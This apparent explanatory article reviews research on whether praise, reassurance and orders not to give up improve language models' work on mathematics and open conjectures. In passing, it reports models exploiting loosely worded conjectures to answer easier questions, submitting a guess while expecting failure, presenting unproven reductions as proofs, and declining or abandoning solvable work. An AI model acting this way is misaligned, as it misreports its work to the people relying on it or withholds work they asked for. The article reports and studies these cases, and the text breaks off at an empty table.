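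If Bloom is right about the mathematics, patience could have been enough to find this proof, but that doesn't explain why the model was patient. Bloom described patience as a trait of the AI, which "does not get discouraged". If models have that trait by default, the orders to continue were redundant. The Decoder instead credited the prompt with making the model persist. That makes sense only if models otherwise tend to stop early, which needs separate evidence. The number of agents may also have mattered, since 64 of them could work through many variations of a labelling even if each gave up quickly.

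## Praise and assurances of ability

OpenAI's prompt contains no praise, but the magazine's advice could still be right, and a model might do better mathematics after reading "I believe in you". Several groups have measured how encouraging, polite, flattering and hostile wording changes models' scores, mostly on questions with short answers.

### How praise could help

A language model learns to predict text, much of it written by people. If encouraging words in that text tend to come before careful work, as they might when a good tutor writes to a student, then encouragement in a prompt could make the model more likely to produce careful work, even if it has no feelings. Encouragement could also make careful work less likely, because people often flatter each other in conversations where nobody is working carefully.

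Praise could also help by making the answer longer, since a model that writes out more of its working has more chances to get a step right or notice an error. If that is the only way praise helps, simply asking the model to show its working would have the same benefit.

An apparent benefit from praise could be due to chance. Almost any change to a prompt changes some of a model's answers, so someone who tries twenty extra sentences and keeps the best one will probably get a better score than with the original prompt, even if none has a lasting effect. Ruling out chance requires many questions, repeated runs and a comparison with added sentences that contain no praise.

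### Encouragement, provocation and criticism

*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison, using 18 short additions to a prompt: six encouraging, six provocative and six critical. Each tone covered the same six themes, including competence, self-belief and progress. For accuracy, the encouraging version was "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", the provocative one was "Show me the right answer." and the critical one was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." This encouraging version expresses thanks, which isn't strictly praise, but others affirmed the model's capability.

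They tested GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model) and two open models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, on 23 tasks. Nine tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the rest were mostly simple exercises such as making a noun plural. The table gives GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy on the harder tasks, averaged over the six additions in each tone. The last row is calculated from their results.

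| Task | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multistep arithmetic | 56.8 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 20.4 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 56.6 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Average without object tracking | 61.1 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 61.3 |

Much of the average improvement comes from the object-tracking task, where all three tones helped and encouragement helped least, so the gain there wasn't specific to praise. The study's best evidence for encouragement is that it still gains about two points when that task is excluded, while the other tones gain almost nothing.

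The arithmetic result is weak evidence that encouragement helps more than criticism. The scores move in steps of 0.4 percentage points, which implies 250 questions, so the model got six or seven more questions right with encouragement and four more with criticism. Chen and colleagues ran the models with some randomness in their answers and report no repeated runs, so a difference of two or three questions could easily be luck. The other two models don't provide a useful comparison, because neither got more than about 1% of the arithmetic questions right in any tone.

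The significance tests don't help much either, because they compare the 18 additions with each other, not with the original prompt. For GPT-3.5, the second, third and fourth encouraging additions did best. If the numbering follows the order in which Chen and colleagues list their themes, these were about the assistant's quality, helpfulness and competence, and did not include the one about self-belief, which is closest to the magazine's advice. For LLaMA 2, provocation worked better than encouragement.

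Chen and colleagues also found that encouragement helped more on harder tasks. GPT-3.5 improved by 3.3 points on tasks where it had originally scored below 60%, but by only 0.7 points where it had scored above 85%. This is weak evidence that praise would help even more on an unsolved conjecture. A score of 97% leaves little room to improve, and the low-scoring group includes tasks on which the original prompt was unlucky, which would tend to improve under any new wording. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna also gained less on the hardest group than on the middle one.

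### The claims of 2023

The idea became popular with EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method by Cheng Li, Jindong Wang and colleagues that adds one of 11 emotional sentences to a prompt. One sentence, "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence", is close to the magazine's advice. Another, "This is very important to my career", stresses the importance of the task without offering praise. Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another.

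Relative improvements can be misleading when the starting score is low. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic test, LLaMA 2's score rose from 0.4% to 1.0% after criticism, which is a relative improvement of 150% but only one or two more correct answers out of 250.

The other famous phrase from 2023 is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found it by having a language model propose instructions, scoring them and asking for better ones. With this phrase, Google's PaLM 2 model scored 80.2% on a test of grade-school mathematics, compared with 71.8% with the older instruction "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. So asking for steps accounts for about four-fifths of the gain over no instruction. The new phrase contains no praise. It also came from a search run on one model, so its success is weak evidence that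 it would help another.

More recent experiments with other forms of emotional wording have had weaker results. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing the user's emotion before each question. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, a happy sentence raised the scores of four models by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or two or three questions out of about 1,300. One of the models, DeepSeek, scored even higher after a sad sentence.

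This doesn't directly contradict EmotionPrompt, because a user's happiness is not praise. The four models also scored between 94% and 95% without any emotional sentence, which left little room for improvement. But Zhao and colleagues also tested other kinds of questions, including medical and social ones, and concluded that no fixed emotion reliably raised scores. They got more consistent gains from a system that learned to choose an emotion for each question.

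Emotional wording has a larger effect when it changes the question itself than when it is in a sentence placed before the question. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that rewriting problems in emotional language, without changing the mathematics, lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all 18 models tested. Across models and tests, the losses were typically 2 to 10 points. Zhao and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions lowered scores by up to nearly eight points.

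### Politeness, tips and threats

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested wording more carefully in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question." They asked every question 100 times with each version.

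On single questions, the results differed widely between the two wordings. GPT-4o scored 61 percentage points higher with one wording than with the other on one question, and 63 points lower on another. Over the whole test, these differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o gave mostly correct answers to slightly more questions when ordered, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave mostly correct answers to more questions when asked politely, by about seven percentage points. That was the only significant difference between the two wordings, and it appeared under only one of the three standards of success that Meincke and colleagues used.

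Testing a prompt's wording on one favorite problem can be seriously misleading. A mathematician could add a kind word, see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, and repeat the comparison many times to be sure. The effect would be real for that problem, but the same word might do the opposite on the next one.

Meincke and colleagues also unintentionally came close to testing praise. Their standard setup included a general instruction that began "You are a very intelligent assistant", which is about as close to strict praise as wording gets. In a footnote, they report no evidence that removing this instruction noticeably changed average performance, although it might change the answers to single questions. This is only a small piece of evidence, because the footnote gives no figures and the instruction also told the model to follow directions.

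In a later report from 2025, the same group offered to tip models and threatened them, and again found no general effect on test scores, despite large swings on individual questions. In the first report, the only change that consistently mattered was removing an instruction about how to format the answer. This reduced the share of questions answered correctly every time by about nine percentage points for GPT-4o and about twelve for GPT-4o mini.

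### Flattery and longer answers

Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested much stronger praise in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. Their flattering prompt began "Oh flawless, brilliant system, your infinite wisdom exceeds all human logic." They compared it with six other tones, from very polite to threatening, on 570 multiple-choice questions spread evenly over 57 subjects, and ran each version ten times. They measured output length in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

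| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, flattering | Change in length with flattery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.84% | 88.63% | +8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.37% | 86.30% | +13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.12% | 89.21% | +16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.25% | 86.84% | +59% |

Flattery made every model's output longer but improved accuracy only for GPT-4o, by less than one point. GPT-4o was even more accurate with a rude prompt, which also produced its shortest answers. This is evidence against the idea that praise helps by making models write more. GPT-5-nano is the most relevant comparison for Sol because it is a reasoning model, and Kumar and Dobariya turned off reasoning in the Gemini models. GPT-5-nano did best with the prompt that included "Are you completely stupid?", and its accuracy with flattery was almost the same as with neutral wording.

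The difference in answer length could come from what the prompts requested rather than from their tone. The neutral prompt asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", while the flattering one asked for "insight". A separate instruction told the models to show their reasoning in every case, but the request for a single letter may still have shortened the neutral answers.

The test also used only one flattering sentence, and few of the subjects it covered were mathematical. Ten runs on the same questions show that a score is repeatable, but not that a different compliment or other questions would give the same result.

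### "I believe in you" in research mathematics

The best-known case for praising a model in research mathematics comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding mathematical objects such as unusually dense packings. In each round, a language model rewrites computer programs, a separate evaluator scores their output, and the better programs go into the next round.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems with Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. He said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) that the system worked better with positive reinforcement. "Like saying 'You can do this' — this seemed to help," he said, adding that the team didn't know why.

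Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains notebooks with the prompts used for many of the problems. One prompt, about Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction), includes the words "Good luck, I believe in you". This is praise in the strict sense, and experts used the prompt for real research. Their experience deserves some weight because they worked with the system for months and had a numerical score for every attempt.

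But they don't appear to have run a controlled comparison. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) has a section on ablations that vary the number of parallel processes and the choice of language model, but the paper doesn't report removing the encouragement. Gómez-Serrano's "seemed to help" fairly describes the evidence. Quanta is less careful in its caption under an excerpt from the Kakeya prompt, writing that mathematicians "have found that AI performs better with encouragement."

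Without a comparison, the effect of praise is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed. Georgiev and colleagues write that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, so later prompts may have combined kinder wording with better mathematical advice. They found that an expert's insightful hint almost always improved the results. The Kakeya prompt also told the model that better constructions were possible, which is information about the problem. In a separate experiment, Georgiev and colleagues compared prompts with and without such a statement, and it made a large difference.

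Praise could plausibly help AlphaEvolve without raising scores on ordinary tests. The system makes thousands of requests to a language model and keeps the best results, so a prompt that produced more varied ideas could help even if the average idea were slightly worse. Georgiev and colleagues found that a search that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker model sometimes beat one that used only the best model, perhaps because of the added variety. It is unknown whether telling a model "I believe in you" also adds variety.

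Running the same problem with and without the encouraging line would test Gómez-Serrano's impression directly and fairly cheaply. For the ablations, the team ran one problem up to 100 times with the same settings, and a series of runs with the cheapest model cost a few dollars and beat the best published result.

### A ceiling on what wording can add

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) suggests how much careful wording of any kind can achieve on a different mathematical task. Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts for a competition about algebraic laws. Each problem gives the model two equations about an operation that combines two elements, and the model must decide whether the first equation always implies the second. For example, giving the same result in either order does not imply that the brackets can be moved, because the average of two numbers is the same in either order but moving the brackets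 can change the result.

The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With no added advice, it got 59.75% of 400 hard problems right. The best prompt raised this to 79.25% by listing small counterexamples and telling the model which check to perform first. Longer prompts were often no better, and the longest one scored lower than no advice.

The improvement of almost 20 points disappeared on the competition's official test, where the best prompt did worse than no advice at all, though a simpler earlier version still helped. Cázares calls the range from about 60% to 79% a saturation region, meaning that further changes to the wording produce unstable gains that don't carry over to other sets of problems. This region is based on one kind of task and mainly one model, and Cázares doesn't present it as an absolute limit.

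Cázares varied the prompts' rules, examples, order and length, but not praise. The explanation offered for the ceiling still applies to praise: "A prompt cannot teach a model the mathematics it does not know". Praise contains no mathematics, so it can only change how a model uses what it already knows. If it is hard to get a lasting gain from useful mathematical advice, praise probably won't do better.

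The results also give a sense of how much scores can vary by chance. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, one prompt scored 73.9% in one run and 79.7% in another. That difference is more than twice the gain in arithmetic that Chen and colleagues found from encouragement, though it came from a smaller set of problems.

### From short answers to long proofs

None of these experiments asked a model to work for an hour on a proof. A short test gives a model little opportunity to give up, so it would miss most of any effect that praise has on persistence. Chen and colleagues print examples that hint at such an effect. After critical prompts on harder tasks, GPT-3.5 sometimes analysed the problem but gave no final answer. These are selected examples, though, and they suggest avoiding criticism rather than adding praise.

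Small effects could also matter more on a hard conjecture than on a test. If one run in 50 found a proof, an increase of two percentage points, about what encouragement gained GPT-3.5 outside the object-tracking task, would double the success rate. The tests don't show that the same gain would carry over to a hard conjecture, but a small average effect on easy questions doesn't prove that the effect on difficult ones is negligible.

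Praise may matter less in a long run, because a compliment at the start would soon be a tiny part of the text the model had read and written. In a system like ultra, the main copy might never pass it on to the subagents. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to tone. Chen and colleagues found smaller differences between their 18 additions with GPT-3.5 than with the two weaker models, and *TEMPER* reports smaller losses from emotional wording for larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model in these tests.

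*HEART* (2025) comes closest to a test over repeated attempts. It describes a method that gives a model emotional cues between tries at a problem. In the validation tests, the most accurate sequence over five rounds alternated positive and negative cues. That pattern is closer to the mixed praise and sternness of Howlett's schoolteacher than to steady encouragement. But changing the cue each time may have helped simply by moving the model away from its previous mistake.

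On this evidence, praise probably raises scores on short questions by a point or two for some models and not at all for others, and criticism or rudeness sometimes works as well. Praise is unlikely to decide whether a model proves a famous conjecture, though nobody has tested that directly. It could matter more if a model stops working on problems it could solve because its estimate of its chances is too low. An assurance of ability would then help if it raised that estimate.

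## Whether models underestimate what they can solve

If a model overestimates its chances of solving a problem, reassurance has no underestimate to correct. Researchers have compared GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts with its results on other open problems, but none of those problems were famous.

### The argument for reassurance

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that models underestimate their abilities because they learned what AI can do largely from text that predates its recent discoveries. He says they therefore decline problems they could solve, and that reassuring them lets them use ability they already have. Goedecke calls a model's picture of its own abilities a belief, but notes that it is not a belief in the human sense.

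Some of the evidence comes from tedious tasks. When asked to count from zero to one hundred, older models would count to ten and then skip to 99 and 100. When asked to review every file in a project, early coding agents would check a few and stop. Goedecke thinks these agents were playing the part of a human, who might find such a request unreasonable. That explains the behavior well, but a model that copies a bored person's shortcut isn't necessarily underestimating what it can solve.

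The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a better example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 called writing them out "impossible". *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, had treated failures on large versions of the puzzle as evidence of a limit on reasoning. Goedecke replies that the models refused to continue, and that a language model can certainly write out a thousand moves.

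Goedecke also tried removing the reluctance by editing a small Qwen model with a tool that strips out a model's tendency to refuse requests. The edited model "cheerfully" attempted the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but failed about halfway through. So in this case there was little hidden ability, though a larger model might have finished. Goedecke concedes that it's hard to tell a mistaken belief about ability from some awareness of a limit on output length.

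For research problems, Goedecke relies on anecdotes. A model told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, will reportedly answer that it can't solve such a hard problem. Anthropic's Claude Mythos kept trying to give up while searching for a breakthrough in cryptography, and its users told it every few hours to keep looking. In Goedecke's paraphrase, the users didn't tell the model that it was able to succeed, so the success that followed isn't evidence that reassurance helps.

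A refusal doesn't prove that a model underestimates itself. If a model would solve a problem once in ten thousand attempts, "I can't solve this" is a fair summary of its chances. Showing an underestimate requires both the model's estimate of its chances and its actual success rate.

### One hundred forecasts

A model is well calibrated if the success rate it predicts for itself matches the rate it achieves. For example, if it gives each of ten problems a 70% chance, it should solve about seven. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) measured the calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes using calculus.

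They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be relatively unknown and half somewhat known in the field. On August 12, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success. It then worked on all of them until September 1, using web searches, computation and several copies running in parallel. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the solutions were then written in Lean. For the harder ones, the Lean code assumes some geometric facts because Lean's library does not yet include them.

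Khaitan and colleagues left 13 conjectures out of the main analysis. Eight already had solutions on August 12, including two the model had found while compiling the list. Three others had no clear true-or-false statement. The wording of the last two omitted conditions, and the model exploited this to answer an easier question than the intended one.

On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, a success rate of 10.3%.

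| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

The model was overconfident in every band. Khaitan and colleagues also computed its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a solution as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, while forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and forecasting 10% every time about 0.09.

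The forecasts still seem to carry some information about which conjectures the model would solve. When one solved and one unsolved conjecture are picked at random, the solved one has the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the AUROC (0.714), which would average 0.5 for random forecasts and equal 1 for a perfect ranking. It measures only the ranking, so adding 30 points to every forecast would leave it unchanged but make calibration much worse.

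With only nine successes, the ranking result is uncertain. Some of the conjectures are closely related, and the same idea solved two or three at once. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this, using a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, so the model may have had no skill at ranking. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, because the interval for the success rate extends only to 18.5%.

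In its failures, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a proof. It gave one conjecture an 85% chance, reduced it to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, and could not establish them. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI guarded against this mistake by telling the main copy to mark such routes as blocked. Assuring a model of its ability would not help prevent this mistake and might make it more likely.

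### How far the result reaches

The most important limit is that the model chose the problems. It kept only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so the study can't detect underestimates among the problems the model rejected. Goedecke's argument is about those underestimates, such as a conjecture that the model rated at 5% but could have solved half the time.

Choosing problems this way also makes overconfidence more likely. If a model's estimates are right on average but each is off by a random amount, the problems with the highest estimates will include many that it happened to overrate. The request for 100 problems may have added to this, if the model found fewer than 100 that it rated at 50% or higher and raised other estimates to fill the list. About a fifth of its forecasts were exactly 50%, the lowest value allowed. These effects could account for part of the 51-point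 gap, but they could produce all of it only if the estimates were very unreliable.

The list also excluded the most famous problems. The cycle double cover conjecture, which had decades of failed attempts behind it, would probably have been too well known to include even if it had been a problem in geometric analysis.

Khaitan and colleagues don't report the exact prompts, the number of agents or how much effort each conjecture received. The time allowed is also unclear, since the original list assumed an investigation of several weeks rather than one or two sessions. These details matter because the study compares forecasts only with what the model achieved, and if it abandoned some problems early, more persistence might have raised its success rate. Other work settled at least three of the 78 failures after the forecasts, so those conjectures were solvable. But even if encouragement to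 continue had tripled the number of solutions, the model would still have solved only 31% of the conjectures, half of what it predicted.

### What models represent and what they say

A model's stated forecast may differ from whatever estimate guides its work. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a problem from them. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain information about that property, whether or not the model mentions it.

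Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on each of seven open models. One predicted whether a mathematics problem was solvable, and the other whether the model would treat it as solvable. The test set had 313 ordinary problems and 1,102 altered versions with essential information missing or contradictory. One altered problem required two letters on a licence plate to be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 answered 1,170 plates, although the first probe detected from its activations that the problem was unsolvable.

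Both probes worked on every model, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 for actual solvability and 0.83 to 0.94 for the model's verdict. The probes relied on partly separate patterns in the activations, so a model can represent that something is wrong with a problem and still produce an answer.

Xiros and colleagues then added a warning that the problem was very likely unsolvable. On the unsolvable problems, the warning mostly changed the signal for the verdict. In Google's Gemma 4, the verdict signal alone flipped in 55% of cases and the solvability signal alone in 8%. If reassurance works similarly, it would change what a model says about its chances more than it changed any underlying estimate. But reassurance may work differently, because it is about the model and the warning was about the problem.

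Changing the verdict can still change what a model does. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compared the solvability probe with the model's written verdict on unsolvable problems in English. Gemma 4's verdict agreed with the probe 27% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 76% when the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer. OpenAI's prompt instead ruled out answering that the conjecture was open. Such a rule could keep a model working on a problem without making it more confident.

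These tests also show a different default error from the one Goedecke describes. Under the ordinary prompt, the models usually tried to solve unsolvable problems, and even the most cautious models declined only about a quarter of them. They rarely declined a solvable problem. But "unsolvable" here means badly posed, and none of the probes measured whether a model considered a well-posed problem too hard for it.

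### Turning confidence up

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to them while the model runs. They can use this method, called steering, to raise something like confidence without relying on the wording of a compliment.

Two studies found that more confidence made models stop sooner or change approach less often. Reasoning models often write down a candidate answer and then keep checking it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising a confidence signal just after a candidate answer made models write about four fewer candidates after it, and shortened the response by an average of 1,323 tokens across three models. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a similar experiment with ten attempts at each of 425 questions from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.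 Steering towards a signal linked to confidence made the model less likely to backtrack (drop a line of reasoning and try another), and steering the other way made it more likely to.

Neither result refutes the advice about self-belief, since the signals seem to reflect confidence in the current reasoning rather than in the ability to solve the problem. A mathematician who is sure that a theorem is within reach has a reason to continue until they are sure they have proved it. Nobody knows whether a phrase such as "I believe in you" would raise either kind of confidence in a model, or which one. More confidence in the current reasoning would be harmful in a search for a proof, because the model has to keep doubting arguments that look finished.

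Steering towards success itself has worked poorly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes tests on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Steering along patterns that predicted a correct answer changed the output but didn't raise the success rate as intended. With steering trained to earn rewards, the model succeeded in 23 of 48 attempts (47.9%), four at each of 12 new tasks, compared with 22 (45.8%) when steered in a random direction and 21 (43.8%) without steering.

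In a note at the end of the post, Goedecke recommends the experiment closest to the magazine's advice. Its author extracted a "motivation" direction from the model Qwen-3.5-27B and boosted it. Goedecke calls this successful but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the model solved more problems or only worked harder on them. That difference matters because of how the edited model failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

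### Famous problems and chosen ones

A model could be overconfident about conjectures it picks and still refuse to attempt famous ones. When it picks, it looks for problems where it sees a promising approach, which it may overrate. When a person names a famous problem, the model may instead rely on decades of text describing it as out of reach, a reputation that an obscure conjecture in a specialist paper doesn't have.

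The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues list allow a rough check of this idea. Among the 92 conjectures that were open on August 12, the average forecast was 65% for the lesser-known half and 58% for the better-known half. The model was somewhat more cautious about better-known problems, as the idea predicts. But it solved eight of the 46 lesser-known conjectures and only one of the 46 better-known ones, so the results justified much more caution. Moderate fame therefore did not make the model underestimate itself, but nobody has measured whether greater fame might.

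The overconfidence on chosen problems was measured in one model and one field. The evidence that models refuse famous problems is anecdotal, and the claim that they do so because they underestimate themselves is conjecture. Testing it would require models to forecast their chances on famous problems and then make serious attempts, even where the forecast was low. OpenAI has published no forecast by its model from before the cycle double cover run, so that success doesn't show whether the model had underestimated its chances.

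Telling a model to try can be worthwhile even if it estimates its chances correctly. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had declined all 87 conjectures because it expected to fail, its prediction would have been correct for 78 of them, but it would have missed nine results. A failed attempt uses some computing time, which may be worth spending for a modest chance at a theorem.

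## Instructions not to give up

An instruction not to give up can only help a model that would otherwise stop too soon. The mathematicians in Howlett's article thought models do this, and OpenAI wrote its prompt as if it expected the same. But models can stop too soon in several ways, and an instruction that prevents one may not affect the others.

### Forms of premature abandonment

On open problems, premature abandonment can mean:

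- declining to try, usually because the problem seems too hard
- answering that the problem is open
- reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem
- returning a partial result with time or computation left over

Returning a partial result is the hardest of these to judge, because an honest partial result is often the best answer available. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists a case where a better answer was available. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave an incomplete result on a problem about matroids, structures that generalize graphs. A program called Rethlas, which makes a model alternate between writing an argument and checking it, found a counterexample in five hours using plain Sol. Liu selected the case and belongs to the group that presents Rethlas as its own, so the case is weak evidence of how often Ultra stops too early.

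Better evidence comes from HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems graded by difficulty. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on failed attempts, some models used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on the easiest. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 79,100 tokens on the easiest level and 54,800 on the hardest, although it was allowed 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar declines, but Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens on the hardest level. The three models whose token use fell each failed only seven problems on the easiest level, so their averages there are uncertain.

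Wang and colleagues also counted how often three of the models changed strategy. All three did so more often, per thousand tokens, as the problems got harder. The simplest explanation, they write, is that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. Its reasoning also contained hints of time pressure, although there was no time limit.

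Still, failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones for all seven models that Wang and colleagues compared this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its max setting, used 39,900 tokens when it failed and 18,400 when it succeeded. So the models did not usually stop at the first difficulty, and some may have stopped because they had run out of useful ideas.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reports the same problem in longer projects. When a model reached a difficult step, it tended to drop its plan and start a completely different one, and over many rounds it never stayed with a plan long enough to finish it. Telling the model to keep working would not fix this, because it can keep working and still abandon every idea it has.

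### How an order could act

A reasoning model ends its thinking by producing a special marker, then writes its answer. An instruction to persist could make that marker less likely at each point, so the model thinks for longer. In a system with subagents, the main copy of the model decides after each round whether to start another or return an answer, and the instruction could make it more likely to start another. An instruction could also rule out particular ways of stopping, as OpenAI's prompt does by forbidding partial results.

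A simple calculation shows how much an instruction not to give up could matter. Suppose each round of work has a chance p of finding a proof, and after each failed round the model gives up with chance q. Its chance of eventually finding a proof is p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 2% and q is 50%, the model succeeds about 4% of the time. If the instruction cuts q to 5%, it succeeds about 29% of the time.

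In this example, the instruction not to give up makes the model work longer but doesn't make it better at mathematics. The average number of rounds rises from about 2 to 14.5, and the chance of success rises by the same proportion. Someone who ran the original prompt seven or eight times would have about a one in four chance of finding a proof, so most of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the wording. The calculation assumes that every round has the same chance of success. If later rounds build on earlier ones, one long run could do better than several short ones. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, the extra rounds are wasted.

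Users can also get extra computation without telling the model not to give up, by choosing a higher effort setting or using a program that makes the model continue whenever it stops.

Adamczewski (2026) used a program of this kind in *OEIS Open* to test models on open conjectures about integer sequences. Each model worked until Lean accepted its proof or disproof, or until it reached a limit, usually on spending. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 of 100 conjectures with up to $200 for each. Across the models, the share solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, an instruction that doubled the length of a run would add about three points.

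Most of those conjectures had probably received little attention. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set a harder test with 68 famous conjectures, taken from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom, who also commented on OpenAI's proof, chose them for their interest and difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol could use subagents and had up to $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture, but it solved none. It had to write every proof in Lean, which made the task harder than the one in OpenAI's prompt. Even so, keeping Sol at work is clearly not enough to make it solve famous problems in general.

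### Forcing models to think for longer

The most direct way to study longer reasoning is to keep the model from deciding when to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a method for this, called budget forcing, in 2025. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, a program suppresses the marker that ends the model's thinking and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. The program can also insert the marker to make the model answer. In early results, a model trained on just 1,000 examples of reasoning improved as it used more computation.

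Later results show that extra reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R1-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, fell from 53.8% to 48.2% when budget forcing stretched its reasoning from 6,000–8,000 tokens to 12,000–16,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the model reasoned for that long without budget forcing, but this comparison is less reliable because harder problems may lead to longer reasoning. On one standard mathematics test, the best reasoning length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest questions and 7,500 for the hardest.

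Training may explain why some models gain so little from extra time. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning and cut off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens, which is a common way to save money in training. An attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward. The models learned to keep their attempts short, and still did so when given more tokens. A Qwen model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens used only about 5,000 on the AIME competition questions, even when it was allowed 64,000. Before this training, it had used about 27,000.

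The habit helped when tokens were limited. With 4,000 tokens available, the trained model scored 35 percentage points higher than the original, which nearly always ran out of tokens before answering. But with 64,000, the trained model scored 30 points lower than the original.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to undo the habit by adding the word "Wait" whenever the trained model was about to finish, up to four times. The model used about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its score did not change on the competition questions, but it rose 2.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 5 points on programming. They concluded that training had shortened the reasoning itself, not just taught the model to stop early. They also report that models largely ignore a token budget stated in the prompt unless trained to follow one, and the same might be true of a demand for eight hours.

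These models have about four billion parameters and are much weaker than Sol. "Wait" is also a crude instruction with no request for a new approach, and a few thousand extra tokens are very different from another round of work by 64 agents. But the experiment shows that a model can stop early and still be unable to make good use of more time, in which case telling it to continue would achieve little.

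### Two hundred random conjectures

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues told OpenAI's models to persist on open problems. They picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random, took one conjecture from each and asked the models to prove or refute it. They ran up to three passes, with each later pass covering only the conjectures still unresolved.

The first prompt called for "a sustained attempt" but described "unresolved" as an acceptable verdict and a claimed proof with a gap as far worse. It also allowed web searches and called for precise citations. The model made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some of its answers seemed more about the literature than the problem.

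Jenne and colleagues therefore banned searching in the later passes. In the new prompt, they also told the model not to discuss whether the conjecture was open, and included the order "Do not stop because the problem is labeled open". They instructed it to try a materially different approach if one failed.

| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
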